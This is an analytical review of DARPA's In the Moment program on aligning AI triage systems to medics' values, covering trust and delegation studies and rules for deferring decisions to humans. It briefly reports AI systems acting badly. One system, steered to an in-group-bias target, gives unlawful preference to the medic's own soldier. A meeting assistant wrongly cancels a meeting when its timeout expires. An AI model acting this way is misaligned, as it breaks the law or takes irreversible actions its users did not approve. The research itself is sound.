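The program treats the bomber. A user can see which numbers led to this choice, including the weight the model gave survival, which was 0.85 for the bystander and 0.9 for the bomber. The difference is harmless here, but no principle justifies it, and in a closer case it could decide who lives. A developer could prevent the difference by requiring the same weight for every patient.

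Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write variations on the original 62 scenarios and kept the best 200. With GPT-4o making the decisions, the baseline system picked the high option 85.5% of the time. Stating the target in the prompt gave 88.0% accuracy on high targets but only 22.0% on low ones. A majority vote over three answers raised these to 89.0% and 49.5%, and DecisionFlow raised them to 90.5% and 68.0%. DecisionFlow thus helped most when the target went against the model's default. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, its average accuracy was only 0.4 points above the majority vote's.

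The result is also sensitive to the cutoff. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 79% with a cutoff of 0.3, but 60% with 0.1 and 62% with 0.5. Chen and colleagues compared the cutoffs on the same benchmark they used for their main result, so part of the gain may come from choosing the cutoff that suits those scenarios. Nobody at a disaster scene could tell whether 0.3 was still the right cutoff.

Three people checked 80 of the program's cases, 40 of them medical, and found that the rating and filtering step was the least accurate. The model also made errors in the final step. In one case, it correctly calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 but then chose the option with 1.17. This is another reason to have ordinary code make the final comparison.

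### Choosing the option nearest to the target

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, few-shot comparative regression, in which the model scores the options and a program makes the final choice. The model sees all the options side by side, with a definition of one attribute and five worked examples from similar scenarios. It scores how strongly each option expresses that attribute, then does the same for any other attributes in the target. The program measures the distance between each option's scores and the target, and picks the nearest option.

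Because the scores don't depend on the target, the program can store them and repeat only the arithmetic if a new commander takes over. But the method is slow, because the prompts are long and each attribute needs its own.

*Steerable Pluralism* used two benchmarks, neither of which involves triage. One contains moral questions from an internet forum, with chatbot replies labeled on six values, such as care, loyalty and authority. The other contains pairs of chatbot replies rated on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. The table gives average accuracy over targets that combine different numbers of these attributes.

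| Benchmark | Model | Target in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Chatbot preferences | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Chatbot preferences | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the preference benchmark, so even the best result is modest. Worked examples didn't improve the prompt method, which suggests that the scoring itself makes the difference. Kaleido did best on triage in *ALIGN* but only slightly better than chance here, so a method's rank on one set of questions is a poor guide to its rank on another.

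Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) also tested a version of the method on triage. In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, they report that it raised the average alignment score by 31% over the baseline system. Their score is 1 minus the gap between the target and the average attribute value of the system's choices. As with the alignment scores that compare distributions, a perfect score doesn't mean that the system and the person agree on each case.

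### Matching several attributes at once

A real medic has more than one tendency, and these can favor different patients. Suppose a surgeon's target is 0.9 for urgency and 0.8 for saving the most lives, and the model scores three options in the surgical case as follows.

| Option | Urgency | Most lives | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Operate on B and C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
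| Short operation on A, then operate on B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

The distance for A is √(0.1² + 0.5²) = 0.51. If the team has only the first two options, the program chooses A. With all three, it chooses the compromise, which it would not choose if the target covered only one attribute.

This calculation treats a gap of 0.1 in urgency as equal to a gap of 0.1 in lives saved. If the squared gap for lives counts double, the distance becomes 0.71 for A and 0.66 for B and C, so the choice between those two options reverses. Kitware has added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the scene, which could supply such weights. Weighting by relevance is sensible, because a preference about searching for more casualties shouldn't matter when everyone is accounted for. But part of the tradeoff would then depend on weights that the surgeon didn't choose.

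Choosing the nearest option can also produce a plainly bad decision. Suppose a surgeon's target is 0.6 for both urgency and lives saved. One option scores 0.9 on both, and another scores 0.6 for urgency and 0.5 for lives saved. The first helps the more urgent patient and saves more people, but the program picks the second because it is closer to the target. A profile describes how someone usually chooses, so a moderate score for saving lives doesn't mean the surgeon wants to save only a moderate number. Removing dominated options before measuring distances would prevent this error.

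Moderate targets can also produce ties when there are only two options. If one option scores 0 for favoring the medic's own unit, the other scores 1 and the target is 0.5, both are equally far from the target. *Steerable Pluralism* leaves such ties out of its accuracy figures, but a medic still has to treat someone first. A medic with a target of 0.5 may have a clear rule, such as favoring the more severely injured casualty and using affiliation only when the injuries are similar. A single number can't express that rule, but the switching points that researchers can estimate from a person's choices could.

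In *Steerable Pluralism*, both prompting and comparative regression did better when the target had fewer attributes. Comparative regression stayed above chance throughout, but prompting did no better than chance when the target included all five preference attributes.

McVay and colleagues provide the best evidence for triage. Systems given a target matched it significantly better than baseline systems did on all four of the program's final attributes, and on several artificial pairs of attributes, such as affiliation with merit and affiliation with "search or stay". They also did better on four-attribute targets taken from real participants, and the advantage held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. The gap between the two kinds of system was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores.

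So a system can be steered toward a real person's profile, at least within the program's scenarios. But a baseline system is easy to beat because it isn't given the target profile. A harder test would load one medic's profile and check whether the system's choices match that medic's more often than those of the medic's colleagues. If they matched everyone's about equally, the hospital could load one shared profile, and care wouldn't depend on who is on duty.

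### Reasoning from past decisions

Another team in the program uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (Rauch, Addison and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for a system that looks for past decisions made in similar situations by people with similar profiles. Before choosing, the system simulates what might happen next, applies rules of thumb, and estimates facts that nobody has observed. It then lists the factors for and against each decision, along with each factor's weight.

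Suppose treating A would give up 0.20 expected lives, and the surgeon's profile has an urgency score of 0.8. The program has two past cases.

| Past case | Expected lives given up by treating the most urgent patient | Decision-maker's urgency score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.2 | Treated the larger group |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.8 | Treated the most urgent patient |

The first case has the same situation as the present one, but its profile differs by 0.6. The second has the same profile, but its situation differs by 0.15. The program follows the second case, which has the smaller total difference, and treats A. If differences in the situation count five times as much, the second case's total rises to 0.75, so the program follows the first case and treats B and C. The second case is also a doubtful precedent, because a surgeon who gives up 0.05 lives for the sake of urgency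 may refuse to give up 0.20. The program has to adjust for that difference, or it will apply a mild preference where the surgeon wouldn't.

This method lets a surgeon look at the precedent and say why it doesn't fit, which is easier than finding a fault inside a language model. Its weakness is that mass-casualty incidents are rare, so most of the cases in a library have to come from simulations. Molineaux, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, ran their experiments in a triage simulation built by CACI, with datasets from Soar Technology and Raytheon BBN.

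A developer can also learn a person's rule from their choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins et al., 2026) did this for kidney allocation, using models that people can read and check. The models were at least as accurate as earlier ones at predicting which of two patients a person would choose. Such a model needs many answers from each person, not just the description that a prompt needs.

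### Medical competence and legal limits

A system can get a high alignment score for expressing the requested attribute without being able to tell a serious wound from a minor one. Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, tested this ability separately with the software from *ALIGN*. They simulated the first 15 minutes after injury for 1,000 casualties, wrote a text description of each casualty, and compared the model's tags with those the START, SALT and BCD Sieve protocols would assign.

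Without a protocol in its prompt, the model didn't come close to following any of the three, and its tags tended to be less urgent than they should have been. Including the protocol helped, and adding worked examples helped further, with the best results for START. For SALT and BCD Sieve, the examples also made the model over-triage more, tagging more yellow casualties red.

The correct tags in this test came from an ordinary program that followed the flowcharts. An aid that receives a casualty's pulse and breathing rate as numbers can use such a program too, and needs a language model only to read a medic's notes. A perfect score would show only that the system follows the protocol.

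A stricter check would also cover treatment. *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment* (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a system's decisions with the US military's guidelines for treating combat casualties, while accepting departures that resemble past departures that were justified. This avoids penalizing a medic's sensible improvisation when supplies have run out. But someone has to review the precedents, because a bad habit that many medics share would otherwise count as a justification.

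Legality is a separate problem, because a system can break the law by following its target. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues illustrate their method with an army medic whose rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and other casualties. A soldier from the medic's unit has substantial internal injuries, and an enemy has a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The baseline system chooses to treat the enemy first, citing the rules. With a target of 90 out of 100 for in-group bias, the system chooses to treat the soldier, citing his closeness to the medic's group.

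The soldier's injuries might have justified the same order, but they weren't the reason given. Treating him has an attribute value of 100, so this unlawful reasoning gets an alignment score of 0.9 out of 1. Merit is another of the four attributes that McVay and colleagues matched, and in war a target for it can reward unlawful choices in the same way. Developers therefore have to run the swap tests on the finished system with the target loaded.

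### Right choices for the wrong reasons

These systems also produce explanations, which a medic may rely on to decide whether to follow the advice. In the voting method, the program randomly picks one of the answers for the winning option and shows its reasoning. That reasoning explains only the one answer and leaves out the subtraction, which may be the only reason the option won.

A model's reasoning can also stray from the question. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* gives an example in which an ambulance has room for one patient, and the crew has already loaded an armed robber when they learn that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. When given a high target for continuing care, the model keeps the robber in the ambulance, as that target requires. It then recommends calling another ambulance for the clerk, which was not one of the options. If the model's choice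 depended on that second ambulance, the choice is weak evidence of what the model would do when no other ambulance exists.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the term "process misalignment" for cases where a model reaches the right decision but weighs the information differently from the organization it serves. In the bomber case, a model asked to reason step by step chose to treat the bomber partly because he might give the police useful information. DecisionFlow made the same choice because of his condition and chance of survival. Both choices count as correct when measuring accuracy, but a physician could fully defend only DecisionFlow's reasoning. The two would also make different choices if the person with useful information had the worse chance of survival.

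*Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* argues that in high-stakes settings, a decision aid should reason much as its user does and report that reasoning faithfully. Methods that choose by arithmetic partly meet this standard. With comparative regression, a user can check exactly why the nearest option was chosen, but can't tell why the model gave an option 0.8 for urgency instead of 0.5, because the explanation beside the score comes from the same model and may not describe what produced it. A developer can test the explanation by changing the fact it cites. If it attributes a high score to heavy bleeding, but the score stays the same when the bleeding is removed, the explanation was wrong.

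### Scenes unlike the test scenarios

Most of the triage results come from short texts with a few listed options. Someone has already decided which facts to include, and each scenario in the original dataset was designed to test one attribute. At a real scene, the aid may receive an incomplete radio report that omits who is bleeding, and it may have to work out the options itself. The 200 scenarios in *DecisionFlow* are a limited test of this kind of change because they are variations on the original 62.

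Methods that rely on examples are particularly weak in situations unlike any of their examples. Comparative regression still retrieves the five most similar scenarios, and case-based reasoning always has a nearest case. After a chemical attack, an aid with a library of bombings and shootings would still find precedents, and its recommendation could look as well supported as any other.

Developers could measure the effect by leaving whole types of incident out of the examples. For instance, they could build the examples from explosions and shootings, then test the system on floods, fires and chemical exposure. They could also rewrite familiar scenes in a medic's shorthand, with some vital signs missing. Veenhuis and colleagues have so far used simple descriptions of injuries, and plan to vary them in a similar way.

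## Whether medics delegate to systems that share their values

Even a system that closely follows a surgeon's profile is useful only if the surgeon lets it decide. The In the Moment program is based on the hypothesis that people delegate more readily to a decision-maker who makes tradeoffs as they do. To test this, researchers showed medics and laypeople triage decisions that resembled their own to varying degrees and asked how much they trusted the decision-maker. Most of the experiments support the hypothesis, though the effect on trust ratings is small. These results do not establish whether a medic *should* rely on a system for this reason.

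### The test DARPA set

DARPA's 2022 call for proposals defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. It uses a model from organizational research, in which trusting someone means accepting vulnerability to their actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. People judge how trustworthy the other party is, weigh their trust against the risk they perceive, and delegate if the trust is greater. The outcome affects how trustworthy the other party seems next time.

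Research on autonomous systems often treats technical performance, such as an error rate, as a reason for trust. DARPA was more interested in human attributes, such as tolerance for risk, and proposed that the alignment score could serve as a proxy for the risk a person perceives in delegating.

In the experiment DARPA sketched, triage professionals compare responses to the same scenarios from an aligned system, a baseline system and an experienced human, whose responses serve as a control. The professionals don't know which responses came from which source, so their opinions about machines can't affect their choice. Developers can produce the baseline by switching off the attribute information in the aligned system and leaving everything else the same.

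| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| How often professionals prefer the aligned system to the baseline | 60% | 85% |
| Intraclass correlation between alignment scores and trust ratings | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| What the system's attributes must match | The largest cluster of experts | One person |

The text of the call gives 80% for the second phase, but Kitware cites 85%. An intraclass correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For measures of trust, DARPA describes values from 0.25 to 0.4 as medium and values above 0.4 as strong.

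The first delegation goal is modest, since people with no preference would pick the aligned system half the time. If each person made one choice, distinguishing 60% from chance would take about 97 people. DARPA says research on triage nurses' performance motivated these goals, but the studies it cites measure how accurately nurses assign categories, not which system people prefer. Reaching 85% therefore wouldn't show that a system is good enough to use.

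### A null result and a positive one

The most detailed account of the early experiments comes from Soar Technology. In its second study, a dry run, Cohn and colleagues showed 32 medics and other clinicians the decisions of anonymous decision-makers. Participants didn't know whether a person or a program had made the decisions, and saw no alignment scores or explanations. After each block of scenarios, they rated how much they trusted the decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate similar decisions to it. The study tested two attributes, saving the most lives and quality of life. Alignment between participant and decision-maker didn't significantly predict trust for either one.

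This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the study could easily have missed a small effect. If the true correlation between alignment and trust is 0.22, a study with one rating from each of 32 people would detect it only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 160 people. Collecting several ratings per person helps, but less than recruiting more people would, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

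Cohn and colleagues blamed the small number of probes, the unclear scenarios, and the systems' training, which had covered too narrow a range of situations. Revising the experiment at that point was reasonable because DARPA had scheduled a dry run in each phase before the main evaluation.

For the next study, the team added injury estimates, shortened the scenarios, and showed participants the options that the decision-maker had rejected. Alignment scores varied more than before, and the aligned systems behaved less like the baselines. Alignment on saving the most lives predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent.

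The team changed several things at once, so the study can't show which change mattered. Seeing the rejected options probably made it easier for participants to notice a tradeoff and compare it with the one they would have made. A medic who sees only a list of treated casualties may not notice that a system shares their priorities, so the effect could be smaller in the field.

When the team rescored the same answers using its method of calibrating profiles against a reference population, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The result for saving the most lives didn't depend on the new scores, but the result for quality of life did, and testing twice raises the risk of a false positive. If alignment on quality of life had no effect, one test at the usual 5% threshold would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time, and at least one of two independent tests would do so almost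 10% of the time. Two scorings of the same answers aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The quality-of-life result is therefore plausible but needs to be confirmed with new participants.

### Whether explanations help

Participants in the Soar Technology studies judged the decisions without knowing the reasons for them. An explanation might increase trust, especially when the medic would have chosen differently. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 263 civilians with no medical training, recruited from Reddit and Amazon's marketplace for online tasks.

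Each participant made choices in four triage scenarios and saw a synthetic decision-maker respond to four similar ones, with injuries and other details changed to make the match harder to spot. For example, both versions of one scenario included a child who would have a better quality of life if treated. The decision-maker made either the same kind of choice as the participant or the opposite kind, and participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. One group could click a button to open an explanation, another saw it automatically and a third got none.

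Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half the trust ratings were "agree" or better for a decision-maker who disagreed, about 65% would be for one who agreed. Neither explanations nor their combination with agreement had a statistically significant effect. The table shows the odds of a higher trust rating implied by the study's estimates, compared with a decision-maker who disagreed and whose explanation was behind a button.

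| Explanation | Decision-maker disagreed | Decision-maker agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Shown automatically | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Smith and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that explanations mattered most when participants already agreed with the decision-maker. Compared with having a button, having no explanation lowered the odds by 36% (odds ratio 0.64) when the decision-maker disagreed with participants and by 10% when it agreed. That difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that explanations mattered more in either case. It also can't rule out a useful effect of explanations, because the 36% estimate is fairly large but uncertain.

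The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 in the Reddit sample and 0.22 in the smaller Amazon sample. A correlation of 0.15 means agreement accounts for only about 2% of the variation in trust ratings. People's ratings must have depended mostly on other things, such as how trusting they are in general or what they thought of a particular scenario.

### Results from military medics

The hypothesis has also held up for attributes other than the one that worked at first for Soar Technology. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented early work, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at a conference in May 2025. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a journal paper published that October, reports two studies. In the first, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across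 six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. The second used a more medically realistic scenario and two kinds of decision algorithm, and alignment again predicted trust and willingness to use the system.

The clearest test with the intended users comes from the 64 military participants in McVay and colleagues' study. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then picked the alignment targets that matched that person best and worst. Participants rated their trust in a system following the best match, one following the worst match, and a baseline system.

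This design improves on a simple comparison with the baseline, where medics might trust a system with a target just because it looks more decisive than one without. A system with the worst-matching target would look just as decisive, so a difference in trust between it and a system with a better-matching target suggests that the content of the profile matters.

The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems followed a single attribute and 0.23 when they followed several at once, and both results are statistically significant. When participants had to choose which system to delegate to, they chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. Even if each participant's choices were so alike that they counted as one observation, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, so this preference is well above chance.

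Medics were also more likely to prefer the aligned system when it matched their values more closely. Each one-unit increase in alignment multiplied the odds of preferring it by 2.75, enough to raise a 67% preference to 85%.

The program has reached DARPA's second-phase target for delegation, but its result for trust falls short even of the first-phase goal, an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The ordinary correlation was only 0.22 or 0.23, and the intraclass correlation for the same data would normally be no higher.

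Medics can strongly prefer an aligned system even if alignment correlates only weakly with trust. Suppose trust in any decision-maker differs from medic to medic, with a standard deviation of one point on the rating scale. On average, medics trust the aligned system half a point more than the baseline, and that gap has a standard deviation of half a point. Medics choosing between the two would then pick the aligned system 84% of the time. Across all the ratings, however, the correlation between alignment and trust would be only 0.23, because most of the variation comes from differences between medics.

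The 85% therefore shows that most medics lean the same way, but not how strongly. The correlation shows that a hospital couldn't predict a medic's trust from an alignment score alone. A skeptical medic might rate a well-matched system lower than a trusting medic rates a badly matched one. This is a problem for DARPA's plan to use the score as a stand-in for perceived risk.

The correlation of 0.22 may also overstate how much alignment would matter in practice. The researchers compared the best available match with the worst, and comparing extremes makes a correlation larger. A hospital choosing between two reasonably well-matched systems would probably see a smaller difference in its staff's trust.

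### The British trials

Researchers at Dstl used the program's methods and equipment in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. They measured each participant's attributes, then had an AI play a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

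The trials could show whether the American results hold in another country's forces, with different training and doctrine. Dstl's announcement gave no results, and Langford, in *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, reported that the analysis was continuing. A trade-press article by Groves mentions early findings that closer alignment could increase confidence in delegating, but it gives no figures, so it adds little to the hypothesis the trials set out to test.

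### Preferring a system and handing over a decision

In the forced choices, even a medic who would never let software choose between casualties had to name the less objectionable of two systems. The researchers counted that as a preference for delegating to it. The 85% is therefore a share of choices between systems, not the share of decisions that medics would hand over.

The two numbers can be far apart. If a medic would rather keep 70% of decisions and would give 85% of the rest to the aligned system, that system would make about 26% of all decisions. A medic who would rather keep every decision could still produce the same 85% in the experiment.

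In *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Jessica Lee (2024) had 132 participants, mostly from one American university, play a clinic doctor who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to maximize the three totals while keeping to a target for the differences between them. After choosing their own 13 patients, they saw a collaborator's recommendation and could keep their own choice or switch.

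No participant switched to a collaborator whose goals differed from their own. When the goals were similar, participants delegated more often to a human collaborator than to an automated one. This supports the program's central idea more strongly than the trust ratings do, because participants had a real alternative. But most participants weren't clinicians, and they could delegate only after doing the work themselves, so switching didn't save them any time. A medic with thirty casualties may accept a less well-matched system if nobody would otherwise examine the last ten. An experiment could test this by letting medics choose between an aligned system, a baseline and their own judgment, then increasing the number of casualties until they can't see them all.

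Lee's result is also relevant to the decision to hide the AI. Hiding it is good experimental practice because it separates the effect of the choices from people's attitudes to machines, but hospital staff would know that they were delegating to software. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI because they thought it less likely to pursue its own interests. Knowing that they are delegating to software could therefore raise or lower medics' trust, and it might also change how much alignment matters to them. A medic may be reassured when a colleague shares their priorities but suspect that software is only imitating those priorities.

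It is also unclear whether the medics were responding to their own values or to a norm they share. If most of them have similar profiles, a system that matches one medic will match most of the others, so either explanation could account for their preference. Researchers could separate the two by showing each medic a system set to a colleague's profile, and medics with unusual profiles would be the most informative participants. If they also prefer the common profile to their own, a hospital could give everyone the same settings and lose little trust.

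None of these experiments tracked patient outcomes. Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could let teams triage and treat larger groups more quickly and so save lives. That may be right, but only if the system sorts casualties at least as well as the medics would, the medics use the time they gain on treatment, and the supplies last. Researchers could check some of this in simulation by comparing expected survivors with and without delegation. The experiments also leave out the last step of DARPA's model, in which the outcome changes the person's trust. Smith and colleagues recommend following users over time, including after the AI makes a mistake.

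### Trust in a shared mistake

A person trusts a system when they are willing to rely on it, and the system is *trustworthy* if it deserves that reliance. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people will trust "and not be foolish to do so", which covers both. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, likewise presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". Cohn and colleagues use the score to measure trustworthiness itself. But the experiments measured only whether people were willing to rely on a system, and people may be willing for bad reasons.

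The civilians in Smith and colleagues' study trusted a decision-maker more when they agreed with it. They had no triage training, so their agreement was poor evidence that it had chosen well.

Agreement is often a good reason for trust, because two people who judge independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. If two medics are each right 80% of the time about whether a casualty has internal bleeding, and they agree after examining the casualty independently, the chance that they are right rises to 94%. If the second medic simply copies the first, the chance is still 80%. A system set to a medic's profile is partly a copy of that medic. When its recommendation matches the medic's decision, the medic may feel that a second opinion has confirmed it, although much of that opinion was originally their own.

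In the surgical case, this could lead a surgeon to trust a system because it repeats the surgeon's error. Suppose the surgeon wants to save the most lives but habitually overestimates how well patients like A do in surgery, putting A's chance at 0.85 when it is really 0.6. The surgeon chooses A because treating A seems to gain more lives than treating B and C (0.85 against 0.8). A profile based on such choices mistakenly records a preference for the most urgent patient. The system has the correct estimate of 0.6 but follows the profile and also chooses A. The surgeon then believes the system shares their values, while the team gives up 0.2 expected lives each time.

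A better system would share the surgeon's actual aim and use the accurate estimate, so it would choose B and C. But it would get a lower alignment score, and if the experiments are a guide, the surgeon would probably trust it less. Showing the estimate separately from the values would let the surgeon see that the disagreement was about A's chances.

The same problem arises with biases that people would not want to defend. A medic who favors their own unit could well trust a system more if it does the same, and that would count as a success in the experiment. Developers who tune a system to increase trust would then be rewarded for reproducing the preference that Article 12 forbids. A more useful measure for judging lawful systems would be how strongly alignment predicts trust when the only remaining differences are ones a medic may act on, such as the weight given to urgency over numbers.

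*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* sets out what a rational person would consider before delegating: how closely the other party shares their values, how accurate its beliefs are, and which actions it can take. Letting an agent handle whatever problem comes up requires almost perfectly shared values and complete confidence in its beliefs, which is rare. But for a particular kind of problem, it can be best to delegate to an agent with noticeably different values if that agent knows more or can do more.

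Suppose one triage system shares a medic's values exactly but misjudges the facts in 30% of cases. Another has values that lead to a different choice in 10% of cases and misjudges the facts in 5%. If the two faults are independent and either one produces a choice the medic would reject on reflection, the first system makes an acceptable choice 70% of the time and the second about 86%, so the medic should delegate to the second. Participants in an experiment who see only the choices, and never learn the true prognosis, might still choose the first, especially if they make the same factual mistakes as it does.

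### Trust when there is no agreed answer

DARPA replies that these objections assume difficult decisions have correct answers to score a system against. Since they don't, it argues, trust needs a different basis. A system is a reasonable candidate for trust if it shows the attributes of people already trusted with such decisions.

People often delegate to each other in this way too. A surgeon leaving for a few hours may have several competent colleagues to choose from. The surgeon can't tell from past outcomes which of them gives the right weight to urgency, because they disagree about what a good outcome is. But the surgeon remains responsible for the ward, and so has a good reason to pick the colleague who will make the choices the surgeon would have made. If that reason is sensible with a colleague, it should probably count for something with software.

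Much of this is persuasive, and critics who demand that a system prove its choices correct are asking for more than any human medic could provide. But the colleagues in the example have already shown that they are competent, so the surgeon doesn't rely on shared values to judge whether they can recognize a collapsed lung. DARPA's targets also come from people with proven skill, but a program doesn't gain that skill by matching their attributes.

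The argument also applies only to the part of a decision that has no right answer. Researchers can check the factual part, such as how long a casualty can wait for surgery, against earlier patients' outcomes. A high alignment score can't make up for errors in that part.

Shared attributes are therefore a better basis for choosing among systems that have passed other tests than for deciding whether to use one. Suppose two systems estimate survival equally well and neither changes its ranking when the casualties swap uniforms, but one gives more weight to urgency and the other to the number of people saved. If hospital policy allows either setting, a surgeon who wants to save the most people has good reason to delegate to the second, which will send the team to B and C. Someone still has to check, before the surgeon leaves, that B and C each have a 90% chance of surviving with surgery.

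## When the system should hand a decision back

A surgeon who leaves a system in charge for two hours will probably want it to contact them about some decisions. DARPA's program didn't test whether a system can identify those decisions, because its 2022 call excluded any system that needs a person for the difficult ones. The military participants who preferred the aligned system 85% of the time were therefore judging systems meant to decide alone. Their preference is evidence about delegation, which a person decides on beforehand, but not about deferral, where the system decides during the event to hand a choice back.

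The exclusion is reasonable for soldiers who have no medic and no radio, since a system that depended on an answer would fail them. But most hospitals and many aid posts can reach someone to ask. Orders can also change during an event, and a profile made last month won't include those changes.

### Imitating, obeying and asking

Suppose a surgeon's past choices favor the most urgent patient, who in this case is A, but an hour ago the surgeon told the staff to save as many people as possible. A system that imitates the surgeon's past choices operates on A, and one that obeys the latest instruction operates on B and C. If the surgeon was talking about the passengers of a crashed bus, and A arrived from somewhere else, the instruction may not cover A, so the system has to guess or ask.

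An alignment score measures only how closely a system matches the surgeon's profile. A system with a perfect score could still ignore an order. It could also follow every order without detecting that one is ambiguous.

A lawful instruction that clearly applies should override the profile, because the profile only predicts what the surgeon would want. Instructions are sometimes worse evidence of that than habits, since a surgeon may give an order in haste or before learning that a second team is on its way. The system should therefore ask the surgeon when an instruction departs sharply from the profile, but it should not silently follow the profile instead.

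### When asking is worth the delay

The basic rule compares two losses. The system should ask when

chance that the medic would choose differently × loss if so > cost of waiting for the answer

Suppose the system is about to send the team to A. There is a 0.3 chance that the surgeon would choose B and C instead, and in that case operating on A loses 0.2 expected lives. Waiting for an answer loses 0.02 expected lives across the three patients. Acting alone has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 lives, which is more than the loss from waiting, so the system should ask. If the other numbers stay the same, it should act alone when the chance of disagreement is below 10%, or when waiting loses more than 0.06 expected lives.

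*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the same rule as a confidence threshold. A system should act only if its chance of matching the person's preference is at least 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error. Here the threshold is 1 − 0.02/0.2, or 90%, and the system is only 70% sure, so it should ask.

The loss in this formula has to reflect the values of the person who would answer. For a surgeon who wants the most survivors, wrongly operating on A loses 0.2 lives. Suppose instead that the surgeon would give up as many as 0.3 expected lives to treat A, the most urgent patient, but the system sends the team to B and C. That saves 0.2 more expected lives, but by the surgeon's values it is worse by the equivalent of 0.1 lives. With a 0.3 chance of disagreement, the expected loss is 0.03, barely enough to justify asking. If the surgeon would give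 up only 0.21 lives, the loss is 0.01, and asking isn't worth the delay even if the system is certain to choose differently from the surgeon.

So under this rule, the system doesn't ask about the closest calls between values, which are often the ones people find hardest. Many would say that a person should make those choices anyway, since A's life depends on them and A's family can hold a surgeon to account. A hospital that agrees can list decisions that always need a person, such as giving a casualty a gray tag, and apply the formula to the rest. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues that software agents should hold back more often, similarly recommends that policy define high-impact actions. It would attach the requirement to specific actions so that a model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request.

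### When the medic is busy or out of reach

If the only surgeon is operating, an interruption might reduce the expected number of lives saved by 0.05, because of the risk to the patient on the table. Asking would then lose 0.07 expected lives in total, more than the 0.06 at stake, so the system should act without asking.

Questions also delay each other. Suppose the surgeon takes one turn to answer each question, and each turn adds a loss of 0.02 for the waiting patients. With one question already in line, asking another adds a loss of 0.04. With two in line the loss is 0.06, no better than acting alone, and with three it is 0.08. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best policy is to defer only when the expected loss from an error exceeds the marginal loss from deferring, which includes the delay that the new question causes to later ones.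 When the queue is full, the system can't defer.

Their model assumes that experts always answer correctly, which makes consulting them look better than it is. It also shows how a system can remain overconfident. The system gets feedback on its answers only when it consults an expert, so if its first few answers happen to be right, it can stop consulting experts and its overconfidence is never corrected. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by starting with a low estimate of its own accuracy and consulting experts more often at first. For triage, a developer should run that phase during training exercises, because a system that learned this way during a disaster would consult medics most often when they were busiest.

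Suppose the radio link is unreliable, and the system acts on its own judgment if nobody replies. Waiting adds a loss of 0.02, and a reply avoids the expected loss of 0.06 from acting alone, so asking is better than acting at once only if the chance of a reply exceeds one in three. If the chance is 20%, asking has an expected loss of 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.068, compared with 0.06 for acting at once. If the link is certainly dead, the system should go straight to the fallback that staff chose beforehand.

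Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, for example "ask the user for five minutes, then act". They saw the need for one when they used software assistants to arrange meetings for a research group in California. An early version waited indefinitely for its user to reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. After the developers added a five-minute limit, one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when time ran out. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. At an aid post, the same faults would leave a casualty untreated, trigger an irreversible decision when time ran out, or make a medic answer the same question repeatedly.

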